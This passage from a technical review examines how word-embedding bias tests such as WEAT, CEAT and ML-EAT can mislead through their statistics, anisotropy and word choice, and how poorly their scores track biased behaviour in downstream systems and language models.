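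To summarise the distribution, they used a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis for combining studies whose true effects may differ. The combined effect size is a weighted average of the individual values:

combined effect size = sum of vᵢdᵢ / sum of vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + σ²)

Here σ² is the estimated variance of the true effects between draws. Vᵢ should be the sampling variance of dᵢ, which is the uncertainty of that one measurement, but Guo and Caliskan define it in the appendix as the variance of the word scores, which is the square of the denominator of d. This variance is usually much smaller than the variation in d between contexts, so the weights are almost equal and the combined effect size is close to a plain average.

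The p-values are a more serious problem. Since d lies between −2 and 2, its standard deviation across draws can't exceed 2. With nearly equal weights, the standard error of an average of 10,000 draws is then at most 2/√10,000, or 0.02, and even a trivial effect is significant. In one test with European American and African American names, BERT has a combined effect size of 0.02 and a p-value below 10⁻⁷. This p-value shows only that the average over contexts is unlikely to be exactly zero. Unlike the permutation test, it doesn't check whether another grouping of the same names would have given an equally large effect.

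The choice of sentences can reverse the sign of an effect size even when the p-values are very small. Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with sentences sampled separately for each model and once with the same sentences for all models. On the test with mental and physical diseases, GPT-2 had a combined effect size of 0.10 in the first run and −0.21 in the second, both with p-values below 10⁻³⁰.

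Guo and Caliskan concluded that ELMo was the most biased of the four models they tested and GPT-2 the least. They found that models whose word vectors vary more with context have less overall bias. This pattern could instead come from the sampling, because drawing one random context per word adds noise that increases the spread within each group. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would lower d from 1.41 to about 0.60 without changing the average gap. A low combined effect size can therefore mean that the association is weak, or that it is strong but the vectors vary a lot from sentence to sentence.

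In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) repeated CEAT and two versions of SEAT, the sentence-based form of WEAT, with both Reddit comments and simple template sentences such as "This is" followed by the word. In the more contextual models, the templates gave larger effects on average. This fits the explanation above, because templates give every word the same context and so should add less noise.

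Their comparison also shows how much the result can depend on the choice of vector. The table gives their replicated effect sizes for two tests, with the target and attribute words unchanged.

| Model and test | Vector of the whole template sentence | Vector of the word in the template | CEAT with Reddit comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names with pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
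| BERT, names with career and family words | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Across eight tests on BERT, the whole-sentence and word versions of SEAT had a correlation of −0.44. In ELMo, the correlation was 0.84. With so few tests, the BERT result could be chance, but it is no evidence that the two versions measure the same thing.

Some earlier disagreements came from programming errors. The original SEAT code extracted ELMo's vectors for characters instead of words. When Husse and Spitz corrected this, the effect size for names with career and family words went from −0.38 to 1.38. Some of their CEAT results also differ considerably from the published ones, though they describe the differences as only marginal. For BERT on the disease test, the combined effect size fell from 0.40 to 0.02. For GPT-2 on a test with intersectional stereotypes, it rose from −0.19 to 0.48, which they attribute to using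 full compound words, such as "fried-chicken" where the original used "chicken".

Despite these problems, *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (2025) applies the conventional labels of small, medium and large to combined effect sizes. Context noise makes these labels even harder to justify than for an ordinary WEAT score, since a "small" combined effect may come from a wide gap between noisy groups.

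### Whitening the vectors

Changing the geometry of the vectors can affect d even when the words and contexts stay the same. Many models are strongly anisotropic, meaning their vectors crowd into a few directions, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. In GPT-2, Ono and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between randomly sampled vectors. They tested whether removing the anisotropy changes WEAT results.

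Their method is called ZCA whitening. For each model, they took a reference sample of up to 100,000 vectors and calculated its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the vectors vary in each direction. They then replaced every word vector x with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening subtracts the average vector, finds the main directions of variation, and divides the vector's coordinate in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so that the transformed sample varies equally in all directions. Ono and colleagues also added 0.001 to each variance to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. They chose ZCA because it changes the original vectors less than other whitening methods do. This choice doesn't affect WEAT, because the methods differ only by a rotation, which leaves all cosines, and therefore d, the same.

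Anisotropy need not affect d at all. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length C and an individual part of length r at right angles to it. The cosine between two such vectors u and v, with individual parts u′ and v′, is

cos(u, v) = (C² + u′ · v′) / (C² + r²)

When we subtract the average cosine with B from the average cosine with A, the C² in the numerator cancels. Each word's score is then the score from the individual parts alone, divided by a number that is the same for every word. If the average cosine is 0.997, the scores are more than 300 times smaller than without the shared part, but d is exactly the same.

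Anisotropy can change d only if it affects the words unevenly. This can happen when the parts of the vectors specific to each word differ in length, or when a few directions have far more variance than the rest. After centring, the dot product of two vectors is the sum of uⱼvⱼ over the main directions j. Whitening divides each term by λⱼ, the variance in direction j. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and contributes −0.10 to the gap, while another has a variance of 1 and contributes 0.02. Ignoring changes in vector length, whitening reduces the first contribution to −0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. The gap changes from −0.08 to 0.019, so d changes sign.

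Ono and colleagues ran the ten WEAT tests from 2017 on seven models, before and after whitening. Two of the models, the SimCSE versions of BERT and RoBERTa, had extra training that spreads their vectors out. The table also gives the models' results on WordSim-353 and STS-B, which measure how well the cosines match human similarity ratings for pairs of words and pairs of sentences, respectively.

| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Significant results lost | Significant results gained | WordSim-353, before and after | STS-B, before and after |
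| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0 | 0.686, 0.661 | 0.707, 0.684 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0 | 0.477, 0.586 | 0.560, 0.599 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 1 | 3 | 0.718, 0.734 | 0.840, 0.786 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 2 | 1 | 0.536, 0.532 | 0.845, 0.811 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 3 | 2 | 0.560, 0.658 | 0.633, 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0 | 1 | 0.446, 0.559 | 0.650, 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 2 | 3 | 0.263, 0.620 | 0.428, 0.596 |

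Whitening reduced the mean cosine to 0.04 or less in every model. Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being significant, 10 became significant and 48 did not change in significance. The total number of significant results fell only from 44 to 42, so whitening mainly changed which associations WEAT detected. The number of changes in each model was not closely related to its anisotropy. RoBERTa, with a mean cosine of 0.954, had only one change, while word2vec, the least anisotropic model, had three.

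Some large shifts leave significance status unchanged. On the test with mathematics and arts, GPT-2's effect size went from −0.58 to 0.69, but this counts as stable because neither value was significant. Ono and colleagues report that 29 of the 70 results changed status or shifted by more than 0.5. That figure leaves out six results that shifted by more than 0.5 but were not significant before or after. Including them brings the total to 35, half of all the results.

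Two of the largest changes were in GPT-2, where d rose from −0.01 to 1.55 on the test with mental and physical diseases and from −0.87 to 1.05 on the test with musical instruments and weapons. The value of −0.87 has a p-value of 0.9993, which Ono and colleagues classify as not significant. But *Global Voices, Local Biases* explains that a one-sided p-value above 0.95 with a negative effect size indicates a significant association in the opposite direction. Before whitening, GPT-2's vectors therefore associated pleasantness more with weapons than with instruments, and whitening reversed this significant association.

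Eight of the 12 lost results came from the three tests with European American and African American names. These eight are not independent, because two of the tests use the same names. In GloVe and word2vec, the effect sizes of those two tests also match each other to two decimal places, both before and after whitening, although the tests should use different attribute words. Ono and colleagues may have used the same attribute list for both tests in these models.

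### Whether the whitened value is more accurate

The case for whitening is strongest for GPT-2. Whitening raised the correlation between its cosines and human ratings on WordSim-353 from 0.263 to 0.620, and also substantially improved its results on STS-B and another set of word pairs. Before whitening, the cosines were a poor guide to which words people consider similar, which left little reason to trust an effect size based on them.

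The evidence for other models is mixed. The sentence scores of BERT and both SimCSE models fell, and word2vec did slightly worse on both benchmarks in the table. These benchmarks are also only indirect evidence about WEAT, because they test whether cosines rank pairs of words or sentences as people do, while d depends on small differences between a word's similarities to two attribute sets. A transformation could improve the overall ranking but still distort those differences.

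Ono and colleagues also argue that, since people robustly associate instruments with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness, a model that seems to lack this association has probably been measured badly. This argument supports whitening for GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, which all gained a significant result on the instruments and weapons test. But it counts against whitening for SimCSE-RoBERTa, whose effect size on that test fell from 1.47 to 0.15. On the disease test, SimCSE-RoBERTa's effect size fell from 1.12 to −0.78, while GPT-2's rose sharply.

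A measurement based on probabilities instead of cosines slightly favours the whitened values for GPT-2. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) insert a target word into a prompt and record how likely the model is to continue with each attribute word. They convert these values into relative probabilities, which replace the cosines in the formula for d. For GPT-2, all ten effect sizes were positive. Among the cosine-based results of Ono and colleagues, six were positive before whitening and eight after it. But whitening also changed the two tests with the same names from positive to negative, so they no longer agreed with the probability-based score. Hodel and colleagues also refined their prompts on GPT-2 partly by looking at effect sizes for these same word lists, so the ten positive results are not an independent standard.

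Whitening also involves choices that could affect d. For the five models that compute vectors from context, Ono and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from sentences, then applied them to averaged vectors of single words. Whitening makes the reference sample vary equally in all directions, but it doesn't guarantee this for the words in the test. Ono and colleagues did not check how the results would change with a different reference text or a constant other than 0.001.

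None of the seven models has a known bias that could show whether the original or the whitened value is closer to the truth. Whitening the BERT models that Schröder and colleagues trained on chosen pronoun probabilities would allow a direct check if the target groups matched the trained biases. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting the whitened results alongside the original ones. If the two values of d have opposite signs, as they do for GPT-2 on instruments and weapons, the sign depends on the geometry and neither value alone establishes the direction of the association.

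## Comparisons with other bias tests and with model behaviour

When an embedding has a low WEAT effect size (d), researchers often still find bias in it with other tests, and systems built on it often still treat the groups differently. Faults in d explain only some of these mismatches.

### Low scores in sentence encoders

The argument that WEAT can show bias but not its absence comes from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, and applied it to seven sentence encoders, models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. The table gives some of the paper's effect sizes for single words and for the same words in simple template sentences.

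| Test | Input | Averaged GloVe vectors | GPT | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | Words | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Sentences | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | Words | 1.41 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| | Sentences | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | Words | 1.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Sentences | 1.74 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

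May and colleagues warned against concluding from BERT's lower scores that it is much less biased than GloVe, because nobody had tried to remove bias from models like BERT, which learned from ordinary text. The flower and insect test supports their warning. On single words, it finds no significant association between flowers and pleasantness in either GPT or BERT. If the test misses an association that hardly anyone doubts, a low score for names means little. On sentences, the test finds the flower association in both models, so BERT's low sentence scores for names are better evidence of a weak association, at least for these names and templates.

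Other results made May and colleagues doubt that the test works on such models. The test with mathematics and arts should give results similar to the one with science and arts, because the contrasts are alike and the lists are the same size. But in the sentence versions, the two p-values were 10⁻⁵ and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 10⁻⁴ for GPT. May and colleagues suggested that the words in a set may not form a coherent concept for these models, or that cosines may be a poor measure of similarity in them. They also reported strange results for ELMo, but those don't count as evidence because they came from code that Husse and Spitz later corrected.

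A model can also score low in one context and high in another. One test measures whether a model associates competence more closely with men's names than with women's. For BERT, d was −0.81 with the names alone, 0.39 in neutral sentences and 1.17 in sentences stating that the person is an engineer. Testing only the names would have missed the association in the context where it matters most.

### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

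Debiasing provides a harder check, because it can lower a bias score without removing the information behind it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiased embeddings. One came from hard debiasing, which removes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along a gender direction and makes neutral words equally close to both members of pairs such as "he" and "she". If the attribute sets contain only such pairs, every neutral word scores zero, and d is undefined or depends on rounding errors. The other embedding, GN-GloVe, was trained to concentrate gender information in one entry of each vector, which users can then drop.

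Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most male and the 500 that leaned most female before debiasing. They then clustered the debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Embedding | Clusters matching gender | Classifier accuracy |
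| --- | --- | --- |
| Before hard debiasing | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| After hard debiasing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Standard GloVe | 100% | 98.65% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) explain that debiasing changes how close a word is to "he" and "she" but leaves most of its other similarities unchanged. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

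WEAT also detected the remaining associations once Gonen and Goldberg replaced attribute words such as "he" and "she", which the debiasing had handled well, with male and female first names. All three gender tests remained significant at the 0.05 level in both embeddings. They reported only p-values, but with eight words per set, even the weakest result (p = 0.0467) corresponds to a d of roughly 0.87. A low d with the treated gender words would therefore have been weak evidence about other words that carry gender.

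Schröder and colleagues reply that the recovered groups may reflect other differences between the words. This is plausible because the most female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones include "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could separate many of them by topic alone. Their 2023 experiment also supports the reply, since the clustering and classification tests tracked the trained bias poorly when an occupation's gender was random and so unrelated to its topic.

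Even so, differences in topic can cause harm. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé classifier that is trained on biased past decisions and learns to favour words typical of male applicants. It could learn this even if none of those words were closer to "he" than to "she".

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, partly avoided the topic problem. They trained a classifier only on gender-defining words, such as "mother" and "father", and tested it on stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer". Some topical clues remain, because the male training words include "congressman" and "salesman", and "maid" is on both the female training list and the female test list.

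They compared the original BERT-large with three debiased versions:

- Context-debias retrains the model so that stereotyped words lie at right angles to gender words.
- Sent-debias removes gender directions from sentence vectors.
- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model on text with swapped gender words.

They then trained each version to recognise people's professions from short biographies. In the table, the recognition gap is the difference between the shares of women and men whose profession the model recognises. The swap effect is the average change in the model's predicted probability when the gender words in a biography are swapped.

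| Version | d | Probability-based bias score | Accuracy on stereotyped words | Recognition gap | Swap effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.78 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 0.62 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.76 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.75 | 0.132 | 0.047 |

Context-debias reduced d by 84 per cent but increased the probability-based score, which measures how strongly a stereotyped word affects the model's choice between male and female words. The classifier could still recover some gender information, and neither measure of behaviour improved. Sent-debias left d unchanged but almost eliminated the swap effect. In this experiment, d was a poor predictor of which method would change the model's behaviour.

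Tokpo and colleagues suggest that Context-debias failed because it treats a limited list of words, which may rarely occur in the biographies. Another possible reason is that BERT's vectors changed while it learned the task, so the finished system did not use the vectors that gave d = 0.260.

### Coreference and hate speech

A single debiasing method can mislead, so comparing many embeddings is a better test. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether d correlates with bias in systems built on an embedding. They used word2vec and fastText embeddings for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They measured bias in coreference resolution with the WinoBias sentences.

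They made embeddings with different levels of bias in two ways. Before training, they removed some stereotypical sentences from the text to reduce the bias, or some anti-stereotypical ones to increase it. After training, they moved the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. They then built a system on each embedding, keeping the vectors fixed, and compared d with the system's gaps in precision and recall between groups. (Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.)

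No relationship held across all conditions. In coreference, d had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec and no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the pooled results showed no clear trend, but for recall the correlation was positive among embeddings modified after training and negative among those modified before it. The Spanish results showed no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

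Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two sides of this comparison often measured different biases. For example, one WEAT test contrasts mathematics with arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings at different levels of bias and added a racial comparison. They computed d once with the standard WEAT lists and once with words from the task data. The table gives the ranges of the rank correlations between d and the gaps in precision, recall and F1.

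| Task | Words from the task | Standard WEAT lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender of the target | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, white and African American English | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With the matched words, d ranked the embeddings in nearly the same order as the coreference gap did, so it can predict model behaviour under favourable conditions despite its mathematical faults. But the correlation is evidence only about stereotypes, because the WinoBias gap, like d, ignores any lean towards one gender that all the occupations share.

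The contrast between the two columns is also hard to interpret because Katô and Miyao changed two things at once. For the matched test, they also used the WinoBias words to make the embeddings more or less biased. For the standard tests, they modified the embeddings with words related to the WEAT lists, which may have left the occupations largely unaffected. The low correlations could therefore come from testing the wrong words, modifying the wrong words, or both.

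Even with the matched words, embeddings with d near zero had a coreference F1 gap of about 0.1. Katô and Miyao warn that replacing the WinoBias test with WEAT could lead researchers to underestimate bias.

Matching the words helped little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao expected an embedding that links a group to hateful words to make the detector flag more of that group's tweets, which would move precision and recall in opposite directions. All eight matched correlations for precision and recall have the expected sign, but only one is significant at the 0.05 level. They suggest that the task may be the reason, because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, and comparing word vectors does not account for this.

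### Biographies, toxic comments and sentence pairs

For one comparison in the 2024 version of *The SAME score*, Schröder and colleagues computed the bias scores on the task's own texts instead of separate word lists. They took 22 language models, each in its original form and in two debiased versions, and kept their vectors fixed. They then trained classifiers on these vectors to recognise professions from biographies or to detect toxic comments. They also tested 26 models on CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. CrowS-Pairs measures bias by how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence.

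For each task, they selected the models whose bias was more than one standard deviation from the average, then checked how often a score identified the more biased of two models, which guessing would do half the time.

| Task | WEAT | SAME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, gender | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Toxic comments, gender | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Sentence pairs, gender | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Sentence pairs, age | 0.00 | 0.75 |

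On the biographies and toxic comments, WEAT did hardly better than guessing, even though the selected models were relatively extreme. Its perfect score on gender in the sentence pairs is less impressive than it looks, because the fractions in the last two rows are consistent with only six comparisons for gender and four for age, and WEAT got every age comparison wrong. Across all the models, the overall scores rarely correlated significantly with bias in the tasks.

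The researchers found a clearer result in the biographies when they looked at individual professions. They removed names and pronouns, then averaged the word scores of the biographies in each profession. In most models, the classifier favoured women more in professions whose biographies lay closer to the female terms. So the word scores used to calculate d contained information about the model's behaviour that the overall comparison lost.

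Part of this loss may come from how the researchers combined the results. Their overall measure of task bias averages the absolute gaps of the professions, so a gap in favour of women counts as much as one in favour of men. The effect size measures a signed difference between two groups of professions. Two models could therefore have the same average gap but very different effect sizes.

### Effect size and accuracy

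In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 versions of CLIP, using words, images or both. They compared d with accuracy on a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. They did not measure whether the models treated social groups differently in those tasks, so a correlation with "downstream performance" need not be a correlation with bias in how the models behave.

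More accurate models had larger effect sizes on the harmless tests. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects and from 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons. The pattern was mixed for social groups. When images served as both targets and attributes, the test with European and African Americans had a correlation of 0.35. Two of the gender tests had negative correlations (−0.51 and −0.27), and most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant.

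A low d on flowers and insects may mean that a model represents the concepts poorly, because a weak model may place pictures of flowers inconsistently, which widens the spread within the group. This is another reason to run a harmless test alongside a social one, as Caliskan and colleagues did.

### Why the correlation may be weak

A weak correlation between d and biased behaviour could have at least three causes. The effect size may summarise the word scores badly, the test may use the wrong words, or the system may learn bias from its task data. To separate these causes, a researcher has to vary the summary measure, the word lists and the task data one at a time.

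| Possible cause | Keep the same | Change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in d | Embeddings, words and task | The way of summarising the word scores | Another summary follows the task bias better than d does |
| Mismatched words | Embeddings and task | The words in the test | d follows the task bias only with words that matter to the task |
| Bias from task data | Embeddings and test words | The training data for the task | The task bias changes although d stays the same |

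The comparison of WEAT with SAME on the same biographies comes closest to the first design. SAME did better, at 0.66 against 0.51 for WEAT, so d may be responsible for some of the weakness. But SAME's overall scores also rarely correlated with task bias, so replacing d would not have removed most of the weakness.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) provides evidence that mismatched datasets can hide a relationship between a bias score and bias in a task, even when the score does not use d's formula. The score in this case measures how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model's vectors. Earlier research had found that it correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset. When the researchers computed the score on WinoBias sentences instead, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). Katô and Miyao could test whether this also happens with d by remeasuring the embeddings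 they modified with the WinoBias occupations, this time using the standard lists.

Tokpo and colleagues showed that changing the task data can reduce the swap effect. They trained the same original BERT on the biographies a second time, adding copies with swapped gender words. The swap effect fell from 0.051 to 0.008, and in a task with toxic comments it fell from 0.116 to 0.010. The starting model's effect size d was 1.675 throughout, so it could not have predicted these changes. The recognition gap in the biographies fell only from 0.135 to 0.122, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs.

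The causes can also act together. In Katô and Miyao's coreference experiment, the matched words produced a strong correlation, but a gap remained at d = 0. The coreference system may have learned this gap from its own training text, or the average difference between the groups may have hidden biases in individual occupations. Training the system on balanced text with the same embeddings would help distinguish these explanations.

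### Associations and decisions in current models

Comparisons on recent chat models mostly use prompts instead of word vectors. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) attributes this shift to the difficulty of interpreting large models' internal representations, and notes that measured associations often diverge from what the models do. WEAT still works on separate embedding models, but the results are then only indirectly linked to chat models. For example, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports effect sizes above 1, but they come from different models than the ones whose hiring behaviour the researchers tested.

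*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that reducing gender bias inside large language models improved fairness between groups in many of the tested settings. However, the researchers found no direct or monotonic relationship between internal bias scores and fairness, so a lower score did not reliably mean fairer decisions.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames. In the association test, each model had to divide 100 probability points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In the decision test, the model scored candidates who were identical except for surname for jobs, university places, fellowships or legal aid.

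Seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common surnames, by as much as 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Yet in five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect on decisions was equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.201 (p = 0.633).

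That correlation is very uncertain. With eight models, its approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79, which includes a strong relationship. The decision effects also varied little, so the association scores had little variation to predict. The stronger evidence is that individual models had large associations and almost no difference in decisions. However, the candidates' profiles contained relevant evidence, and a surname might matter more in a decision based on less information.

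Qwen 3.7 Max also gave candidates with elite surnames 2.74 points less than the same candidates without names, and those with common surnames 3.28 points less. Comparing the two surname groups shows only the 0.54-point difference between them and removes the much larger penalty they share. The effect size d likewise removes any association that both target sets share.

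## How to tell what a small effect size means

An effect size near zero may mean that the words have no association with the attributes. It can also occur when both groups lean similarly toward one set of attributes, when a stereotype divides the words within each group rather than between the groups, or when the word lists are too short to measure the difference. Researchers can usually tell these cases apart by calculating a few more numbers, mostly from word scores they already have.

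### Three lists with an effect size of zero

In each of these invented lists, X and Y both have four words with the same four scores, so the gap and d are both zero.

| List | Scores in X, repeated in Y | d | Overall mean | Standard deviation | Mean absolute score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No association | 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Skew | 0.21, 0.19, 0.21, 0.19 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
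| Cross-cutting stereotype | 0.20, −0.20, 0.20, −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The permutation test can't distinguish the lists either. The second list is the first with 0.20 added to every value, and the third is the first with every value multiplied by 20. Neither change affects the ranking of the regroupings. Of the 70 ways to split eight words into two sets of four, 17 give a positive gap, so the published formula gives p = 0.24 for all three lists.

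The overall mean and the standard deviation are enough to tell the three lists apart. Only the skewed list has an overall mean far from zero, and only the cross-cutting list has a large standard deviation. The mean absolute score separates the unbiased list from the other two but is the same for both of those. Apart from rescaling, the mean and standard deviation are the skew and stereotype scores of Schröder and colleagues, and the mean absolute score is their SAME.

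Even when the effect size is small, a long list can contain one strongly biased word. In a list of n words, one word's score can lie up to √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 3.9 for 16 words and 7 for 50. It is therefore worth reporting the largest absolute score or plotting all the scores, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* does for its 40 job postings.

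When d is small but not zero, its meaning also depends on the gap between the two mean associations. An effect size of 0.3 could be a gap of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.01, or a gap of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The second gap is 20 times as wide, and d may be low only because a single extreme word inflates the standard deviation.

These numbers need a reference point, because a score of 0.01 may be negligible in one model and substantial in another. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, recommend using control words as a reference point. They re-examined a study that used MAC, the average cosine distance, on religious words and stereotypes. Its researchers had treated a MAC of 0.859 as a sign of bias because they assumed that unrelated words have a distance of 1. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added neutral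 words and found that many were just as close to the religious words. They also added a second control list of ordinary words for human attributes, since words about people may be closer to religious words than other neutral words are.

With WEAT, an analyst can score some neutral words against the same attribute sets and compare the mean and standard deviation of their scores with those of the target words. If occupations and household objects both lean towards the male terms by 0.05, the lean probably has little to do with occupations.

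### The three levels of ML-EAT

The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) of Wolfe and colleagues builds some of these checks into the test itself. Level 1 is the ordinary effect size d. Level 2 gives each target group its own effect size. For X, this is

(mean cosine of X with A − mean cosine of X with B) / (standard deviation over the attribute words)

The numerator is the mean word score of X, so it still shows a lean toward one attribute set when Y shares that lean. Level 3 gives four values, the average cosine between each target group and each attribute set, and does not divide them by anything.

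Each of the two target groups can lean towards A, towards B or towards neither, so there are nine possible patterns. Wolfe and colleagues name and diagram each one. In the test with young and old people's names, both groups lean towards the pleasant words, a pattern they call "A-Uniform".

Level 2 is most useful when d, the Level 1 effect size, is low. On the career-and-family test, CLIP with a prompt had a d of 0.29, but the two groups of names had Level 2 effect sizes of 1.25 and 1.09, both significant. The base version of GPT-2 had an even lower d, 0.08, but Level 2 effect sizes of 1.31 and 1.30. In both models, both groups of names leaned towards career, which can't be seen from d alone.

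Level 3 gives reason to doubt the GPT-2 result. The average cosines in that model were between 0.97 and 0.99, so the Level 2 effects of 1.3 come from differences of about 0.02 at most. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, the average cosines ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5. Wolfe and colleagues use Level 3 to check for anisotropy, because if every group has a cosine near 1 with every attribute set, cosine similarity hardly distinguishes between words, and the test may be unreliable.

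Ono and colleagues advise checking for anisotropy before using any measure based on cosines. The check can indicate that d may be wrong, but it can't settle the question, because anisotropy need not affect d, and whitening changed some results even in word2vec, the least anisotropic model they tested. The check is particularly important for low scores. GPT-2's effect size on the disease test was −0.01 before whitening and 1.55 after.

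Level 3 also shows that a high score can come from small differences in cosine. With GloVe vectors, the mathematics and arts test had an effect size of 1.05, but the differences in average cosine were only about 0.01.

ML-EAT would identify the skewed list in the table above but not the cross-cutting one. In the cross-cutting list, X and Y both have a mean word score of zero, so Level 2 gives zero for both groups, just as it would if the words had no association at all. ML-EAT averages over each target group, so unlike the standard deviation of the word scores, it still depends on how the analyst divided the words.

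### Testing one word at a time

Testing each word separately avoids the partition altogether. The single-target version of WEAT, known as SC-WEAT, goes back to the gender scores that Caliskan and colleagues computed for 50 occupations. For a word w, it is

(mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of w's cosines with all the words in A and B)

The numerator of the SC-WEAT effect size is the word score s(w), so the effect size is zero when w is equally close to A and B. It is undefined if all the cosines are identical. SC-WEAT would give large values for every word in both the skewed and the cross-cutting lists, as long as each word's cosines did not vary too much within A and within B.

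That condition matters because SC-WEAT has the same weakness as d, except that the spread is among the attribute words. The table gives three invented examples with two attribute words in each set.

| Cosines with A | Cosines with B | Word score | SC-WEAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.502, 0.501 | 0.499, 0.498 | 0.003 | 1.90 |
| 0.60, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

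The first two words have the same SC-WEAT value, although the first leans towards A a hundred times as far as the second. The third leans much further than the second but has a far lower value, because its cosines vary so much within each attribute set. A low SC-WEAT value therefore doesn't prove that the lean is small, and the raw word score should be reported with it.

Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply a test of this form to people instead of words. They add a private token for each social media user to BERT's vocabulary, put it at the start of each of that user's posts, and train the model further so that the token's vector summarises how the user writes. They then measure whether this vector is closer to one set of attribute words, such as words for gun safety, than to another, such as words for gun rights. They test users separately because an average over a whole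 forum can hide opposite associations among its members, as d hides a cross-cutting stereotype.

POLAR's permutation test shuffles the attribute words between A and B, since a single target can't be regrouped. It does this 2,000 times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the original in either direction. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by the number of shuffles plus 1, so the smallest possible value is 1/2,001 (about 0.0005) rather than zero.

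Testing many users also produces false positives. One of the datasets has 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts. If none of these accounts had an association, a threshold of 0.05 would still flag about 114. POLAR corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it declares significant. The procedure sorts the N p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05k/N, and declares the first k results significant. With 2,280 accounts and a minimum p-value of 0.0005, it declares either no results significant or at least 23.

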